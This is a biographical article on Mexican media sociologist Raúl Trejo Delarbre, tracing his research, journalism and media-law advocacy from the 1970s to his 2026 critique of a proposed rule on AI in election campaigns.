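# Raúl Trejo Delarbre: media sociologist, columnist and communication researcher at UNAM

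## Training at UNAM and early studies of the press and television, to 1992

Raúl Trejo Delarbre is a Mexican sociologist and journalist who writes about the press, television and the internet. Since 1974 he has worked at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), the country's largest public university. He also writes for newspapers and magazines, often about the media he studies. By 2019 he had published about twenty books, but his byline on *Un mexicano constructor*, a column that year in the magazine *Etcétera*, carries only the description "Periodista" (journalist).

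He took all three of his degrees at UNAM. A speaker's profile from Mexico's National Electoral Institute (INE) lists them as a bachelor's in journalism, a master's in Latin American studies and a doctorate in sociology. He teaches in UNAM's Faculty of Political and Social Sciences and is a senior researcher at the university's Institute for Social Research (IIS). The National System of Researchers (SNI), a public scheme that ranks academics across Mexico, places him at level III.

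In *Universitarios ante las tecnologías digitales*, an interview with Laura Regil Vargas some time after Mexico's 2012 elections, Trejo complained that his undergraduates still studied much as he had in the 1970s. A teacher assigned thirty or forty pages of a book, the students photocopied them, and few read the whole book. He thought this was wrong but admitted that he did it too. When students brought him long strings of quotations, he told them that their own interpretation was missing. He advised them to narrow a topic before searching the literature, because a search on Facebook in general turns up far too much, while one on its uses in education is manageable. He partly blamed hiring, saying that the teachers who asked for videos instead of essays were mostly young and paid by the hour, and that Mexican universities had no policy for giving them permanent posts.

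### Press, television and the right to information

When Trejo began his career, the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed Mexico for more than four decades. Most newspapers were privately owned, but they depended on the government for advertising and on a state company, PIPSA, for newsprint. Televisa, a private company formed by a merger in 1973, controlled most of Mexican television and faced little competition for the next twenty years. It gave the government friendly coverage and operated with little government interference. The broadcasting law dated from 1960.

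In 1977 President José López Portillo's government added a sentence to Article 6 of the constitution saying the state would guarantee the "right to information". Nobody had settled what the phrase meant or which law would put it into practice. The argument over it drew communication researchers into politics and gave Trejo a subject for more than a decade.

It also gave the researchers a reason to organise. On 24 April 1979, fifty-four of them founded the Mexican Association of Communication Researchers (AMIC) at the Xochimilco campus of the Metropolitan Autonomous University in Mexico City. The fullest account of its early years is Luna López's UNAM undergraduate thesis, *Descripción y análisis de la Asociación Mexicana de Investigadores de la Comunicación* (1994), which draws on the association's archive and interviews with members. She interviewed Trejo, whom she counts among the founders,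 so on some points the thesis gives his own version of events.

In a document that Luna López reprints, AMIC explained what it meant by the new right to information. It started from freedom of information, the liberty of any individual to gather and publish news without obstruction by the state. AMIC argued that in an unequal country, only people with the money to own a newspaper or a station can make much use of that liberty. It described the right to information as the social counterpart of that liberty, covering both receiving and sending news. The right therefore required access to the media for citizens who did not own any. AMIC concluded that the law should treat the mass media as public services, and that tolerating monopolies endangered the right.

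The difficulty with this is that a public service answers to the state, and the Mexican state already had a strong hold on the press. The document addressed this briefly, proposing that the state be able to impose only those restrictions that followed from the constitutional right itself. The principle is sound, but it leaves open who would enforce it against a government that had faced no serious electoral rival for half a century.

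On 3 July 1980, during public hearings on the subject, AMIC gave the Chamber of Deputies a 420-page study with proposals for each medium. Nine members, not including Trejo, had written it. In an interview for the thesis, Trejo said he had helped write a longer proposal, in twenty volumes, with a group that included Fátima Fernández Christlieb (AMIC's first president) and Raúl Fuentes Navarro. By his account, it started from a diagnosis by the president's communications office and ended with two volumes of draft law. Neither the study nor the proposal became law.

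Trejo's explanation of the failure contains most of what he then believed about Mexican media. He said the idea of reform came from Jesús Reyes Heroles, a senior PRI politician who thought that opening the party system would be incomplete without changing the media as well. López Portillo liked the idea but put his effort into the electoral half. In Trejo's view, the hearings were a kind of masquerade because the state had never decided on a real reform. The leader of the PRI majority in the Chamber, the newspapers *Excélsior* and *El Heraldo*, and Televisa all opposed any new law. They had little ideology in common, but he thought they shared an interest in lax rules, which let owners do much as they pleased without answering to society or the state.

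He was a party to the dispute, and he mostly blamed the owners. He gave less attention to a second cause, that no political party except the Communists pressed the matter. If that is right, Televisa and its allies faced little opposition.

In August 1981 Trejo wrote a paper on workers and the right to information for an AMIC event. The association's magazine, *Connotaciones*, published a condensed version in its third issue, in September 1982. He argued that most supporters of this right came from popular movements and wanted a democratic country. Unions, he wrote, disagreed about a great deal but agreed that union action would be narrow and rather pointless if it did not extend to rights of this kind. He also argued that workers who took part in a cultural project of their own would go on to democratise their unions, and that democratic unions would help democratise the country.

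The last step is the weakest, at least in Luna López's summary. Many of Mexico's big unions were part of the PRI's structure, and their leaders had good reason to resist the change Trejo Delarbre was counting on. The paper is still a useful guide to his interests at the time. He valued the right to information well beyond its use to journalists, as a means for organised people to take part in politics.

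*Connotaciones*, the magazine that published it, suited Trejo Delarbre, who worked in both journalism and academic research. Miguel Ángel Granados Chapa, a well-known newspaper journalist, edited the magazine, which lasted four issues. It published conference papers and thesis chapters alongside interviews and political comment.

### President of AMIC, 1985–1987

Under the first statutes of AMIC, a professional body, applicants had to work in communication research, have a member's backing and submit a piece of their own work. The assembly elected an executive committee every two years by secret ballot, and the president chaired meetings, represented the association legally and reported to members once a year. The Communication Initiative, in *Asociación Mexicana de Investigadores de la Comunicación*, says that AMIC evaluates research projects, regularly takes part in public debate on information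 law and holds an annual forum where researchers share results. AMIC (2014) publicly objected to the government's telecommunications and broadcasting bill, and CONEICC's *Informe Comite Coordinador octubre 2025 febrero 2026* (2026), a report by Mexico's council of communication schools, mentions a recent AMIC webinar.

The field that the association represented was small and poor. Fuentes Navarro (1998), in *La emergencia de un campo académico*, describes it with a term he and Enrique Sánchez Ruiz had used in 1989, "triple marginality". Communication research was marginal within the social sciences, the social sciences were marginal within science, and science was a low priority for the country. AMIC counted 209 communication researchers in Mexico in 1986, three quarters of them in the capital.

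The assembly chose Trejo as president in March 1985, at AMIC's third national meeting. He had been an ordinary member of the previous committee. One of the meeting's three working sessions dealt with moving communication out of the capital, and AMIC made some progress towards this during his term. His vice-president, Sánchez Ruiz, was a researcher at the University of Guadalajara, and AMIC formally set up a branch in Jalisco, the state whose capital is Guadalajara. The branch issued publications and appeared regularly at academic forums. Luna López credits this activity with keeping the association going through the economic crisis of the 1980s. The first three national meetings were held in Mexico City, but the fourth, in February 1987, took place at the University of Guadalajara. There the members elected Sánchez Ruiz to succeed Trejo, who moved to the advisory council.

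His programme is harder to establish. Luna López writes that the "fourth committee" wanted to go beyond denouncing the media and offer analysis and proposals, and that it promised a survey of the state of communication research. Trejo's committee is the fourth in her list of officers. But she also writes that the fifth encouraged members to take part in the National Council for Culture and the Arts, which the government created only in December 1988, when the fifth committee on her list had about three months left to serve. She may well have numbered the committees one too low in that passage, in which case the programme was Sánchez Ruiz's. The survey also supports this, since the two books that came out of it, one of them compiled by Sánchez Ruiz, appeared in 1988.

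The events around the end of his term are better documented. In March 1987 AMIC, the education ministry, a government youth agency and a students' association held a national forum in Mexico City on young people's part in the media. Trejo and a colleague, Fernando González, coordinated the forum, which drew more than 220 papers. Trejo had handed over the presidency only weeks before, so much of the preparation probably took place during his term. In April the Congress of Labour, the umbrella body of the large unions, held a meeting on communication that discussed how workers should use the media and how they might learn to watch and read more critically. Trejo spoke there and acted as the link between the unions and AMIC, returning to the subject of his 1981 paper.

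He was also one of eight members who wrote media proposals for the next government. AMIC presented them to the press on 30 June 1988, days before the presidential election, and invited the PRI and two opposition forces to comment.

Luna López gives a mixed verdict on AMIC's first fifteen years. Its meetings gave researchers a place to argue and compare results, but about twenty people did most of the organising, and work from outside the capital remained marginal despite the Jalisco branch. AMIC also never became the authority on cultural policy that it had hoped to be, partly because several similar bodies were competing for the same role.

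### The books

Televisa was the natural target for a group with these concerns. Luna López lists *Televisa, quinto poder* (Televisa, the fifth power) among AMIC's collective books. Trejo followed it in 1988 with *Las redes de Televisa* (Televisa's networks), a 310-page volume he coordinated for the publisher Claves Latinoamericanas.

One contributed chapter in Trejo's book came from a study of regional television that AMIC and the Universidad Iberoamericana, a private university in Mexico City, began in June 1987. María Antonieta Rebeil and Rosario de la Torre coordinated the study, which aimed to find out what audiovisual projects existed in the different states. An article appeared in the journal *El Cotidiano* that summer, followed by a conference paper in Mazatlán. Both came within weeks of the start, so they can only have been first impressions. The study ended in January 1988, and its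 results appeared in the book as an essay subtitled "the beginnings of independence from centralism".

So the book did more than criticize Televisa. Readers who thought the company was too powerful would also want to know whether anything else could grow beside it, and the regional systems were one possibility. The word "beginnings" in the subtitle is suitably cautious.

The other books of the period deal with newspapers and with the public. *La prensa marginal* (The marginal press) was in its third edition by 1991, published by El Caballito, which had also published *Connotaciones*. *Ver, pero también leer* (Watch, but also read), a 166-page book on television and the press subtitled "from consumption to democracy", appeared in 1992. One of its two publishers was the National Consumer Institute, a government agency. This was an unusual publisher for media sociology and suggests that Trejo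 was writing for ordinary viewers as well as colleagues. Cal y Arena published the 246-page *La sociedad ausente* (The absent society), subtitled "Democracy and the media", the same year. As Trejo remembered the 1980 hearings, society had been absent from them too, and officials and owners had settled the matter between themselves.

By the early 1990s he had also returned to the question of media law, with more modest proposals. He told Luna López that regulating the media had become almost taboo in Mexico and that any new attempt would have to fit new times. He said people could demand a right of reply on radio and television, like the one that already existed for the printed press, and an update of the 1960 law, whose drafters had known nothing of satellites, dish antennas or videotext, an early system for sending pages of text to a screen. He also described a proposal for a federal code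 of social communication, modelled on the electoral code, with general rules of conduct and a code of ethics. A group of journalists and researchers had signed it on Mexico's press freedom day, 7 June, including the editors of three national dailies, *El Nacional*, *Unomásuno* and *La Jornada*.

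## Etcétera, the internet and media reform, 1993 to 2016

In 1992 Trejo was editing *Política*, a weekly supplement of the government's daily newspaper, *El Nacional*. He left that year, and several colleagues resigned too. Another daily, *Unomásuno*, agreed to run an almost identical supplement but cancelled it after the poster announcing it had gone to press. The group had finished pages stored on disk and nowhere to publish them. They founded a company and started *Etcétera*, a weekly magazine of politics and culture. Its first issue came out on 4 February 1993, with Trejo as director.

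### A weekly for people who had already read the papers

In February 1995, when *etcétera* was two years old, Trejo told de la Garza Campero that he and his colleagues had started the magazine as both a political and a professional response to leaving *El Nacional*. De la Garza Campero, the graphic designer who produced the first thirty-one issues, reports the interview in her thesis, *Diseño y producción del semanario etcétera* (1995). In her view, the founders wanted to defend press freedom but cared most about carrying on with their profession.

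The staff was tiny. Ana L. Galván ran the administration and edited alongside Marco Levario Turcott, José de Jesús Murillo and Susana Alicia Rosas. They had a secretary, a messenger, two telephone lines and two typewriters, and they paid outside firms for typesetting, design and printing. Trejo had already run another weekly, *Punto*, for several years.

They began with 110,000 new pesos, about US$35,000 at the time. Trejo expected the money to last six issues, but it barely covered two. He borrowed money and lent the magazine some of his own savings. Some advertisers also helped by paying early, instead of after the three to eight months that public-sector payments usually took. About 80 per cent of the magazine's income came from advertising and the rest from sales. Trejo said the editors tried to label advertisements clearly so that readers would not mistake them for articles. Some of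 the advertisers were evidently public bodies, so the magazine still relied partly on government money, although it had begun with a break from a government newspaper.

Trejo intended *Etcétera* for people who had read the day's newspapers and wanted more, not for a mass readership, and he particularly hoped to attract students. It ran interviews, polls, reviews, poems and many translations, along with essays that could reach sixty typed pages or more. He chose a large tabloid format partly to fit these long texts and partly to distinguish the magazine from its competitors. He described the staff as modest intermediaries between a part of society and a part of the academic world.

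He also told de la Garza Campero that the reader is not always right and he sometimes chose an article for what it might teach. An editor who depended on newsstand sales would have found that policy hard to keep up. *Proceso*, a weekly of news and analysis, was printing at least 250,000 copies in 1995. *Etcétera* could manage with far fewer readers as long as advertisers wanted to reach them.

In 1998 Trejo was still director and also wrote a daily political column for *La Crónica de Hoy*, according to the author's note to his article *Veinte años de prensa en México* (1998). In the article, he asked how far Mexican journalism had changed in twenty years.

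### Books on the media and the early internet

He kept up his academic work alongside the magazine. UNAM's *Semblanzas PUN 2023* (2023), a collection of profiles of university prizewinners, records that he joined the SNI in 1996, reached the university's top research grade in 2000 and rose to SNI level III in 2011. In 1994 he also won the National Journalism Prize for opinion and analysis.

That year he published *Chiapas, la comunicación enmascarada* (Chiapas, masked communication), a detailed survey of how the media covered the Zapatista uprising, the armed indigenous revolt that had begun in the southern state of Chiapas in January. *Volver a los medios* (Back to the media, 1997) dealt with the public responsibilities of the press and broadcasters. *Mediocracia sin mediaciones* (2001) and *Simpatía por el rating* (2010) together examined eighteen years of election coverage. *Poderes salvajes*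 (Savage powers, 2005), subtitled "Mediocracy without counterweights", covered relations between the media, the state and society.

According to UNAM, Trejo held that the media do not produce behaviour mechanically, and that their influence depends on each person's circumstances. A word like "mediocracy" suggests that the media can control how people think or vote, but it fits his view if the media's power works mainly on politicians, who may fear a hostile broadcaster whether or not it can change votes. The subtitle of *Simpatía por el rating*, "politics dazzled by the media", supports this reading.

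His first book on the internet, *La Nueva Alfombra Mágica* (The new magic carpet), appeared during the magazine's early years. It won a 1995 essay prize from Fundesco, a Spanish foundation that promoted the social uses of communications. Fundesco in Madrid and Diana in Mexico published it in 1996, with a subtitle referring to the "uses and myths" of the internet. UNAM calls it the first book in Spanish on the internet that was not a technical manual. The book was certainly early, but UNAM's claim comes from a text honouring him and is hard to prove.

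Lucinda Covert-Vail, of New York University's libraries, described its contents in a review, *La Nueva Alfombra Magica* (2006). That is the date a blog reposted the review. She probably wrote it in late 1998 or soon after, because she mentions the destruction caused by Hurricane Mitch as current news. Trejo covered uses of the internet including distance education, research, e-mail, discussion groups, online news, shopping, working from home and politics. He also discussed hackers, copyright, encryption and the problem of judging the quality of information.

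Most of the myths seem to have been hopes of the time. One was that the network would make poor countries more independent. Trejo thought it might instead create new forms of dependence on rich ones, with Latin Americans consuming information and supplying none. Another was that the internet could solve the problems of development by itself. Citing the researcher Soledad Robina, he replied that it could not, though it might be indispensable for planning, education and spreading scientific knowledge. Many people in the region had no telephone, let alone a computer.

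He therefore argued that the state had to take part. He believed the early internet owed much of its goodwill to its origins in universities and non-profit organisations, and he feared commerce would displace them. He thought markets alone would not protect society's interests, so governments should build infrastructure, train people and plan nationally, without regulating too heavily. He also thought Latin American countries could work together, as the European Community did, helped by the language most of them shared.

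Most governments in the region were instead moving towards privatisation. The PRI government's hold over the press also made Mexico an awkward place to argue for his proposal. But paying for cables and training gives a government less control over content than supplying newsprint, so the proposal was less risky than it might sound.

Covert-Vail found the book accessible and free of jargon and political polemics. She thought Trejo's fear that Latin Americans would be mere consumers was a little dated, because the region's own websites had since multiplied. He returned to that fear nearly twenty years later, when he talked about his students.

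By then the subject had become an academic field. He had taught a graduate seminar on the internet and the information society since about 2000, and from 2004 to 2019 he coordinated a seminar for about twenty Mexican specialists on research methods and the future of the media. He and Gabriel Sosa Plata surveyed Mexican research on the internet, cyberculture and telecommunications in a 2008 book chapter, *Campo nuevo, problemas viejos* (New field, old problems).

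### Living in the Aleph

*Viviendo en el Aleph* (Living in the Aleph) came out in Barcelona in 2006. The title refers to a story by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges about a tiny point in a cellar from which a person can see every place in the world at once. Trejo used the point as a metaphor for the internet, and he treated the amount of information online as one of the internet's defining features.

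Trejo Delarbre had been thinking about this since his first internet book. In its opening chapter, he called the "information society" an aspiration more than a definite project, and quoted a study of European progress towards it. According to the study, the more information a society generates, the more it needs to turn that information into knowledge. People can therefore have plenty of information and be no better informed, if they lack the time or skill to make sense of it.

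In an interview published in the journal of ALAIC, the Latin American association of communication researchers, Regil Vargas asked Trejo how students coped with this abundance. He answered that people born in the 1990s were the first real digital natives in Mexico, where the internet came into wide use some years late. He said they looked for information online often, confidently and naively. Many treated Google as an authority and sometimes took a lie for the truth. They had no trouble with the devices, but he thought many were still behind in judging what they found. The interview probably dates from 2013, because Trejo refers to changes in media law that had begun that year.

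He also thought they consumed much more than they made. Only one of his forty-six new undergraduates kept a blog, though all of them used e-mail and nearly all had Twitter and Facebook accounts. He saw few digital newspapers or multimedia projects even from communication students, and he suspected that they made many of their videos because a teacher had asked for them.

He offered this only as a teacher's impression of one class. It was also a poor test of creativity because, by his own account, young people already thought of blogs as something from the past. Elsewhere in the interview he said that students were very creative on social networks, where they mixed links and multimedia, but that they brought none of this to their coursework, for which they used a computer as he had once used a typewriter. Part of the reason was that some families could not afford the equipment.

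Regil Vargas wanted teachers to use the networks students were already on. Trejo had published a chapter in 2012 calling for a sociology of Facebook, but he doubted its value as a teaching tool. He said students thought of it as a place for friends, and that no conclusive studies showed whether a class group there helped them learn more. His own first-year course had a blog where he posted five to eight pages of notes for each class, along with the readings and a space to continue the discussion. He called this a primitive use of the internet and admitted he had not got any further.

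He also had doubts about the university. He asked why students would keep coming to a classroom if the best teachers in the world offered courses online. The reasons he could think of were habit, the diploma and the need for something to do. He said that he owed everything to the university, but that it was becoming less necessary because it no longer had a monopoly on learning. He thought that heavy internet users already lived in the Aleph, and he confessed to feeling nervous during the interview because he had not yet switched on his computer. He said the important thing was to live both with the Aleph and with the many people who were less saturated with information.

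### Public space and the public sphere

Trejo took his main theoretical idea about the internet, the public sphere, from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In Habermas's account, a public sphere developed in eighteenth-century Europe when private citizens began to argue about public affairs in coffee houses, salons and journals. They expected the better argument to prevail, whatever the rank of the person making it. Habermas thought commercial mass media later weakened such debate.

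Trejo distinguished public space from the public sphere, two terms that people often use interchangeably. He told Regil Vargas that public space is the whole setting in which messages circulate, including news, e-mails, gossip and idle talk. The public sphere is the part of it where people deliberate, giving reasons that others can examine and dispute. He described this as an intentional reading of Habermas and credited several of Habermas's interpreters for it.

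The distinction applies to any medium. In his view, a newspaper is almost entirely public space and contributes to the public sphere only when it prints a reasoned argument that readers can discuss. Even opinion pages did this less and less, because columnists were replacing analysis with visceral complaints. By the same standard, the long essays in *Etcétera* were an attempt to enlarge the public sphere, even though this meant a small audience.

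He first set out this view of the internet at length in the article *Internet como expresión y extensión del espacio público* (2009). He concluded that the internet belongs to both public space and the public sphere. In his view, an intense and open process of political socialisation takes place there, in which people form and absorb political ideas, but the internet's contribution to deliberation on public questions has considerable limits.

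In the interview a few years later he was gloomier. He said the internet had always contained a public sphere, but only in very small segments that were getting harder to find. Twitter, which then limited messages to 140 characters, left no room to explain anything, in his view. It could lead readers to blogs, books and magazines, and he followed several accounts that did this, but he said few people used it that way. He did not blame the technology alone. He called the internet a collection of mirrors of humanity, and said that ordinary conversation is also mostly chatter. He added that in Mexico, political institutions had changed faster than citizens' habits of tolerance and debate.

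Trejo said that nobody needed to count posts to see how rare reasoned argument was. It may have been a small share of posts, but a small share of an enormous number can still be a lot. The internet could have given Mexicans more serious debate than they had ever had in print, while making it harder to find among everything else. Trejo's observations don't settle whether this happened or serious debate declined. Only a count over several years could establish a decline.

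He can also seem too hard on messages that contain no argument. A slogan or a joke can put a subject on the agenda, and the argument may come later and elsewhere. The student protests of 2012, which Trejo discussed in the same interview, are a good example.

### AMEDI, media law and #YoSoy132

Trejo was president of the Mexican Association for the Right to Information (AMEDI) from 2009 to 2011, according to his INE profile. AMEDI is a civil association that campaigns on media law and the right to information, so the post brought him closer to campaigning than AMIC had. Cal y Arena also published his 235-page book *La televisión y la educación para la ciudadanía* (Television and education for citizenship) in 2009.

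His proposals for media law had changed less than the media had. He had earlier called for a right of reply on the air and an update of the 1960 law, and in 1996 he added a public role in building and planning the internet. The "counterweights" in the subtitle of *Poderes salvajes* referred to a power able to restrain Mexico's large media companies, which he thought the country lacked. He also presented his proposals directly to legislators in hearings and consultations on the media.

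Much of this became law soon after his presidency ended. A constitutional reform in June 2013 defined broadcasting and telecommunications as public services, as AMIC had argued three decades earlier. It created an autonomous regulator, the Federal Telecommunications Institute, with powers to act against dominant companies, and ordered an auction of frequencies for new national television networks. Congress set the detailed rules in a new telecommunications and broadcasting law, passed in July 2014 despite AMIC's objections to the bill, which replaced the 1960 law.

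Trejo gave the student movement #YoSoy132 part of the credit. It began in May 2012 at the Universidad Iberoamericana, after students protested against Enrique Peña Nieto, the PRI's presidential candidate. When politicians suggested that the protesters were not really students, 131 of the protesters made a video in which they held up their university cards, and supporters joined by declaring themselves number 132. The movement accused the big broadcasters of favouring Peña Nieto and demanded more democratic media.

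That demand delighted Trejo, who had been making similar criticisms since before the students were born. He told Regil Vargas that the students had probably contributed to the legal changes. The claim is plausible but hard to test. Peña Nieto won the election, and in December 2012 his government and the main opposition parties signed the Pact for Mexico, a broad agreement that included telecommunications reform. The parties had their own reasons to want the reform, and the protests may have made it harder to drop.

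He was much less impressed by the students' arguments, which he found few and poor. He had read many of their blogs, attended their meetings and debated with them. He called the video with the cards a stroke of advertising genius, but he could not recall any later video, blog or Facebook page of theirs that added to reasoned discussion of the issues they cared about. He thought they had spread slogans instead, and that Twitter was teaching them to shorten political messages the way television does when it squeezes them into twenty or thirty seconds. He similarly complained that candidates of every party preferred attacking their rivals and promoting themselves to making an argument.

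Trejo said that he had to be rigorous even with people he liked, and he was rigorous here. But he judged the students by how well they reasoned, and a protest movement also has to get attention, which the video did within days. Researchers and lawyers, Trejo among them, had been making detailed proposals on media law since 1980, and politicians had not acted on most of them. The students may have helped more by making the subject hard to ignore than they would have by writing another proposal.

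In *Alegato por la deliberación pública* (A plea for public deliberation, 2015), Trejo Delarbre argued that democracy depends on the circulation of ideas and that societies need to promote that circulation actively.

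## Columns, disinformation and artificial intelligence, 2017 to 2026

By 2018 Trejo's column in *La Crónica de Hoy*, a Mexico City newspaper, had gone from daily to weekly. It came out on Mondays as "Sociedad y Poder" (Society and power) and was still running, with an occasional week off, in the autumn of 2019. His April 2019 piece in *Etcétera* was a reprint from the newspaper.

He wrote mostly about national politics, but in September 2019 he also wrote columns about creationism and about Carlos Denegri, a journalist of an earlier generation notorious for selling favourable coverage. His most frequent subject was Andrés Manuel López Obrador, the left-wing politician who won the presidency on 1 July 2018. In *Cuatro semanas* (2018) (Four weeks), published at the end of that month, Trejo Delarbre admitted that four weeks were too few to judge a government that had not yet taken office. But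 he wrote that only the president-elect's personal will held its programme together, and that promises of austerity conflicted with a very expensive plan to move government offices out of the capital.

He also sometimes criticized terms that his own side liked to use. In *Desacreditar a la sociedad civil* (Discrediting civil society, 2018), he called "civil society" an ambiguous and even irritating expression, and complained that some people claimed to speak for all of it when they belonged to one part. He thought the real problem was how people appropriated or condemned the term.

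### An argument about the 1970s

Trejo Delarbre's *Valentía, provocación, desmemoria* (Bravery, provocation, forgetfulness, 2019) is a good example of how he argued in the column. In September 1973 an urban guerrilla group, the Liga 23 de Septiembre, tried to kidnap the Monterrey businessman Eugenio Garza Sada and killed him when he resisted. Forty-six years later Pedro Salmerón, a historian with a government post, called the guerrillas brave and lost his post in the row that followed. Some officials and supporters of López Obrador's party, Morena, also praised the guerrillas.

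Trejo began with the dictionary definition of "brave" and said that the guerrillas met it, but added that many had been provocateurs and saboteurs, and that some were murderers. He also found the outrage against Salmerón excessive, but he rejected the idea that armed struggle had been the only choice open to young people who wanted to change Mexico.

He first listed what else was happening in 1973. The Communist Party was returning to public life after years of operating almost in secret, and the engineer Heberto Castillo was touring the country to found a workers' party. UNAM's administrative staff had won recognition for their union after a long strike. In October alone, workers began more than a thousand strikes over pay.

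He then quoted what the left had written at the time. A magazine supplement edited by the writer Carlos Monsiváis called the attacks suicidal exhibitionism that strengthened the most reactionary groups. The Communist Party's congress said the guerrillas were drawing valuable people away from the mass movement. A Communist university newspaper and a magazine of dissident electrical workers suspected that provocateurs had infiltrated the armed groups. Trejo also recalled guerrilla attacks on the left itself. In 1977 a Liga squad murdered Alfonso Peralta, a Trotskyist teacher who had helped build UNAM's union, and left beside his body a list of other university teachers it threatened to kill.

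The old newspapers are strong evidence that much of the left rejected the guerrillas at the time, and few columnists would have looked them up. They are weaker evidence of infiltration, which the two publications raised only as a suspicion. Activists also had fewer legal options than Trejo's list suggests, because the Communist Party could not run its own candidates until after the political reform of 1977. Trejo did acknowledge the fear and persecution that activists faced, and he called the government's repression of the guerrillas terrible and illegal.

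### Why false claims spread

In April 2017, three months after Donald Trump became US president, the magazine *Letras Libres* brought Trejo together with three other journalists. In *Los medios mexicanos, ¿a la altura de lo que demandan los ciudadanos?*, Romero Puga (2017) asked them why people believed plainly false claims.

Trejo began with Mexico's history, not the internet. He said that Mexicans had long been suspicious of official accounts, with good reason, because the government was opaque and the press rarely investigated it. Readers had relied on political columns for glimpses of what was really going on, so many became used to half-confirmed stories and never learned to check one source against another. He thought most of the media were still backward and complacent, and reported more of what people said than facts. He blamed this partly on a lack of money and skill, and partly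 on the public for not rewarding the outlets that did investigate.

Trejo Delarbre attributed the low credibility of the press to how it was funded. He argued that many Mexican newspapers needed only to please their largest advertiser, the state, whereas a newspaper that depends on readers has to be believed. He said that President Enrique Peña Nieto's press office still sent many outlets daily instructions, and that officials used advertising to buy front-page headlines and punish critics. Another participant, José Pérez-Espino, recalled that Peña Nieto had promised before taking office to regulate government advertising.

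Trejo argued that journalists were still needed because their work goes beyond recording events, which a person with a phone can do. They also have to recognise what is news, explain its context and rank it against the day's other news. He thought readers chose a newspaper largely for its ranking, whereas on social networks a report is jumbled with jokes and home videos. He made a similar case in Guadalajara, where, according to the Universidad de Guadalajara, he said that the digital age made journalists' work more necessary.

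He approved of the American newspapers and broadcasters that were checking Trump's speeches live, but he doubted that they reached enough people. In Mexico, he said, a UNAM survey had found that 52 per cent of people got their news mainly from television, 20 per cent from the internet and only 8 per cent from newspapers. Peniley Ramírez, a reporter for the broadcaster Univision, was more hopeful. She pointed out that during a campaign every candidate has a reason to publicise a rival's lies, so fact-checks would spread easily. That would help them reach more people, though voters may not trust a correction from the other side. Mario González, a presenter at CNN en Español, feared that journalists could expose every lie and still change nothing.

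The journalists also discussed who should watch the media. Trejo complained that Mexican reporters had a pact not to criticise each other, which they summed up in the saying "dog does not eat dog". He wanted them to evaluate their own work regularly and noted that media in other countries had ombudsmen to deal with the public. But he thought the telecommunications regulator's rules on audience rights went too far. He said it was reasonable to separate advertising from programmes, but nobody could draw a clear line between information and opinion when so much journalism mixed the two.

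For the 2018 election, Trejo Delarbre said the media should identify false news and check what politicians said, pointing out their useful ideas as well as their mistakes. He hoped this would leave room for some deliberation.

### The death of truth

Three weeks after that election he returned to the subject in *La muerte de la verdad* (2018) (The death of truth), a column about a new book by the American critic Michiko Kakutani. Kakutani argued that lies and wishful beliefs were displacing facts in public life, and that postmodernism, which questions whether objective truth exists, was partly to blame. Trejo largely agreed, and wrote that media scholars had made the same error when they taught, without qualification, that reality is an ideological construction.

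Trejo Delarbre accepted that people interpret public affairs differently according to their experience, family and culture, but he argued that reality also contains hard facts, which should be the substance of the news. He argued that conservatives had found the idea that there are only perceptions convenient, because it lets a school give religious accounts of creation the same weight as evolution.

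The distinction is sound, but the history is less convincing. People believed conspiracy theories long before postmodernism, and most people who think the Earth is flat have probably never read French philosophy. Trejo also wrote that people in other periods had often compared politicians' words with the facts, which is hard to reconcile with his statement a year earlier that for decades few Mexican newspapers had tried to do so.

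In a postscript, he applied the column's argument about respect for facts to López Obrador. The electoral institute, INE, had just fined Morena over a trust fund for victims of the 2017 earthquakes. López Obrador denied any wrongdoing and called the fine an act of revenge. Trejo described the institute's investigation as scrupulous and accused López Obrador of attacking the truth and behaving like the chief of a faction. One reader commented that the postscript was unnecessary and that the courts would settle whether the charge was justified. In August 2018 the federal electoral tribunal annulled the fine. Trejo had treated a disputed finding as an established fact, though the annulment doesn't show that López Obrador was right about the motive.

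He later took up the same themes in a book, *Posverdad, populismo, pandemia* (Post-truth, populism, pandemic).

### Conversations with ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The following year, Trejo Delarbre published *Inteligencia artificial*, a 142-page book subtitled "conversations with ChatGPT", with his regular publisher, Cal y Arena.

A blurb on BookBeat, a subscription service for audiobooks and e-books, appears to describe the book. According to the blurb, generative AI both attracts and alarms people, partly because some of its creators have given dark warnings about it, but the most unsettling thing is how simple the conversation is. A user can, in the blurb's description, chat with the program as if with a person and forget that it is a computer interface. The blurb is too brief to establish how Trejo conducted his conversations or what he concluded about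 accuracy and authorship. The book seems to have attracted little published criticism.

The worry about easy conversation differs from his earlier complaints about the internet. He had criticised Twitter for leaving no room to explain anything, but a chatbot will explain at any length. The risk is that people believe a fluent answer whether or not it is correct, much as his students had trusted whatever Google found. Any judgement in the book applies to the systems of 2023, which mostly exchanged text with one person at a time. Later systems also produce convincing images and sound and can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

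### How not to regulate AI

By 2026 he was writing about AI as a problem of electoral law. In January President Claudia Sheinbaum, López Obrador's successor from the same party, announced that her electoral reform would regulate the use of AI in campaigns, according to a press summary from the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house of Congress. In the same summary, Ricardo Monreal, a leading Morena deputy, argued that AI was already changing daily life and the state, and that countries urgently needed to understand and regulate it.

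The lower house rejected the reform on 11 March 2026. Trejo thought it did so for political reasons and ignored the faults in the AI clause. Because he expected the government to try again through ordinary legislation, he examined the clause in detail in a chapter titled *Cómo no regular la inteligencia artificial* (How not to regulate artificial intelligence, 2026). It appeared in a collection critical of the reform, published by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation close to the Christian Democrats.

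The clause covered all election-related content altered with AI "or any other technology". The sender had to label it. Radio and television stations and digital platforms had to identify unlabelled content, warn the public about it and prevent its circulation.

Trejo thought the clause was both too broad and too narrow. It would have applied to campaign advertisements, but also to a teenager's joke image, a private WhatsApp message or an academic analysis. Even drawing on a candidate's photograph would have counted, since a pencil is a technology. He called such supervision a form of prior censorship, even if nobody could carry it out. But because the clause referred only to altered content, it seemed to leave out videos that AI creates from scratch, which are often the most deceptive.

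He also objected to giving the job to broadcasters. Mexican parties cannot buy airtime. Since a constitutional reform in 2007, the INE has distributed their advertisements to stations, which must air them in time reserved for the state. Congress adopted that system because television and radio networks had refused some parties' paid advertisements and charged parties different rates. He argued that Sheinbaum's clause could have let a station keep a party off the air again, by alleging that its advertisement contained unlabelled AI. Foreign companies such as Meta, the owner of Facebook, might have ignored the law.

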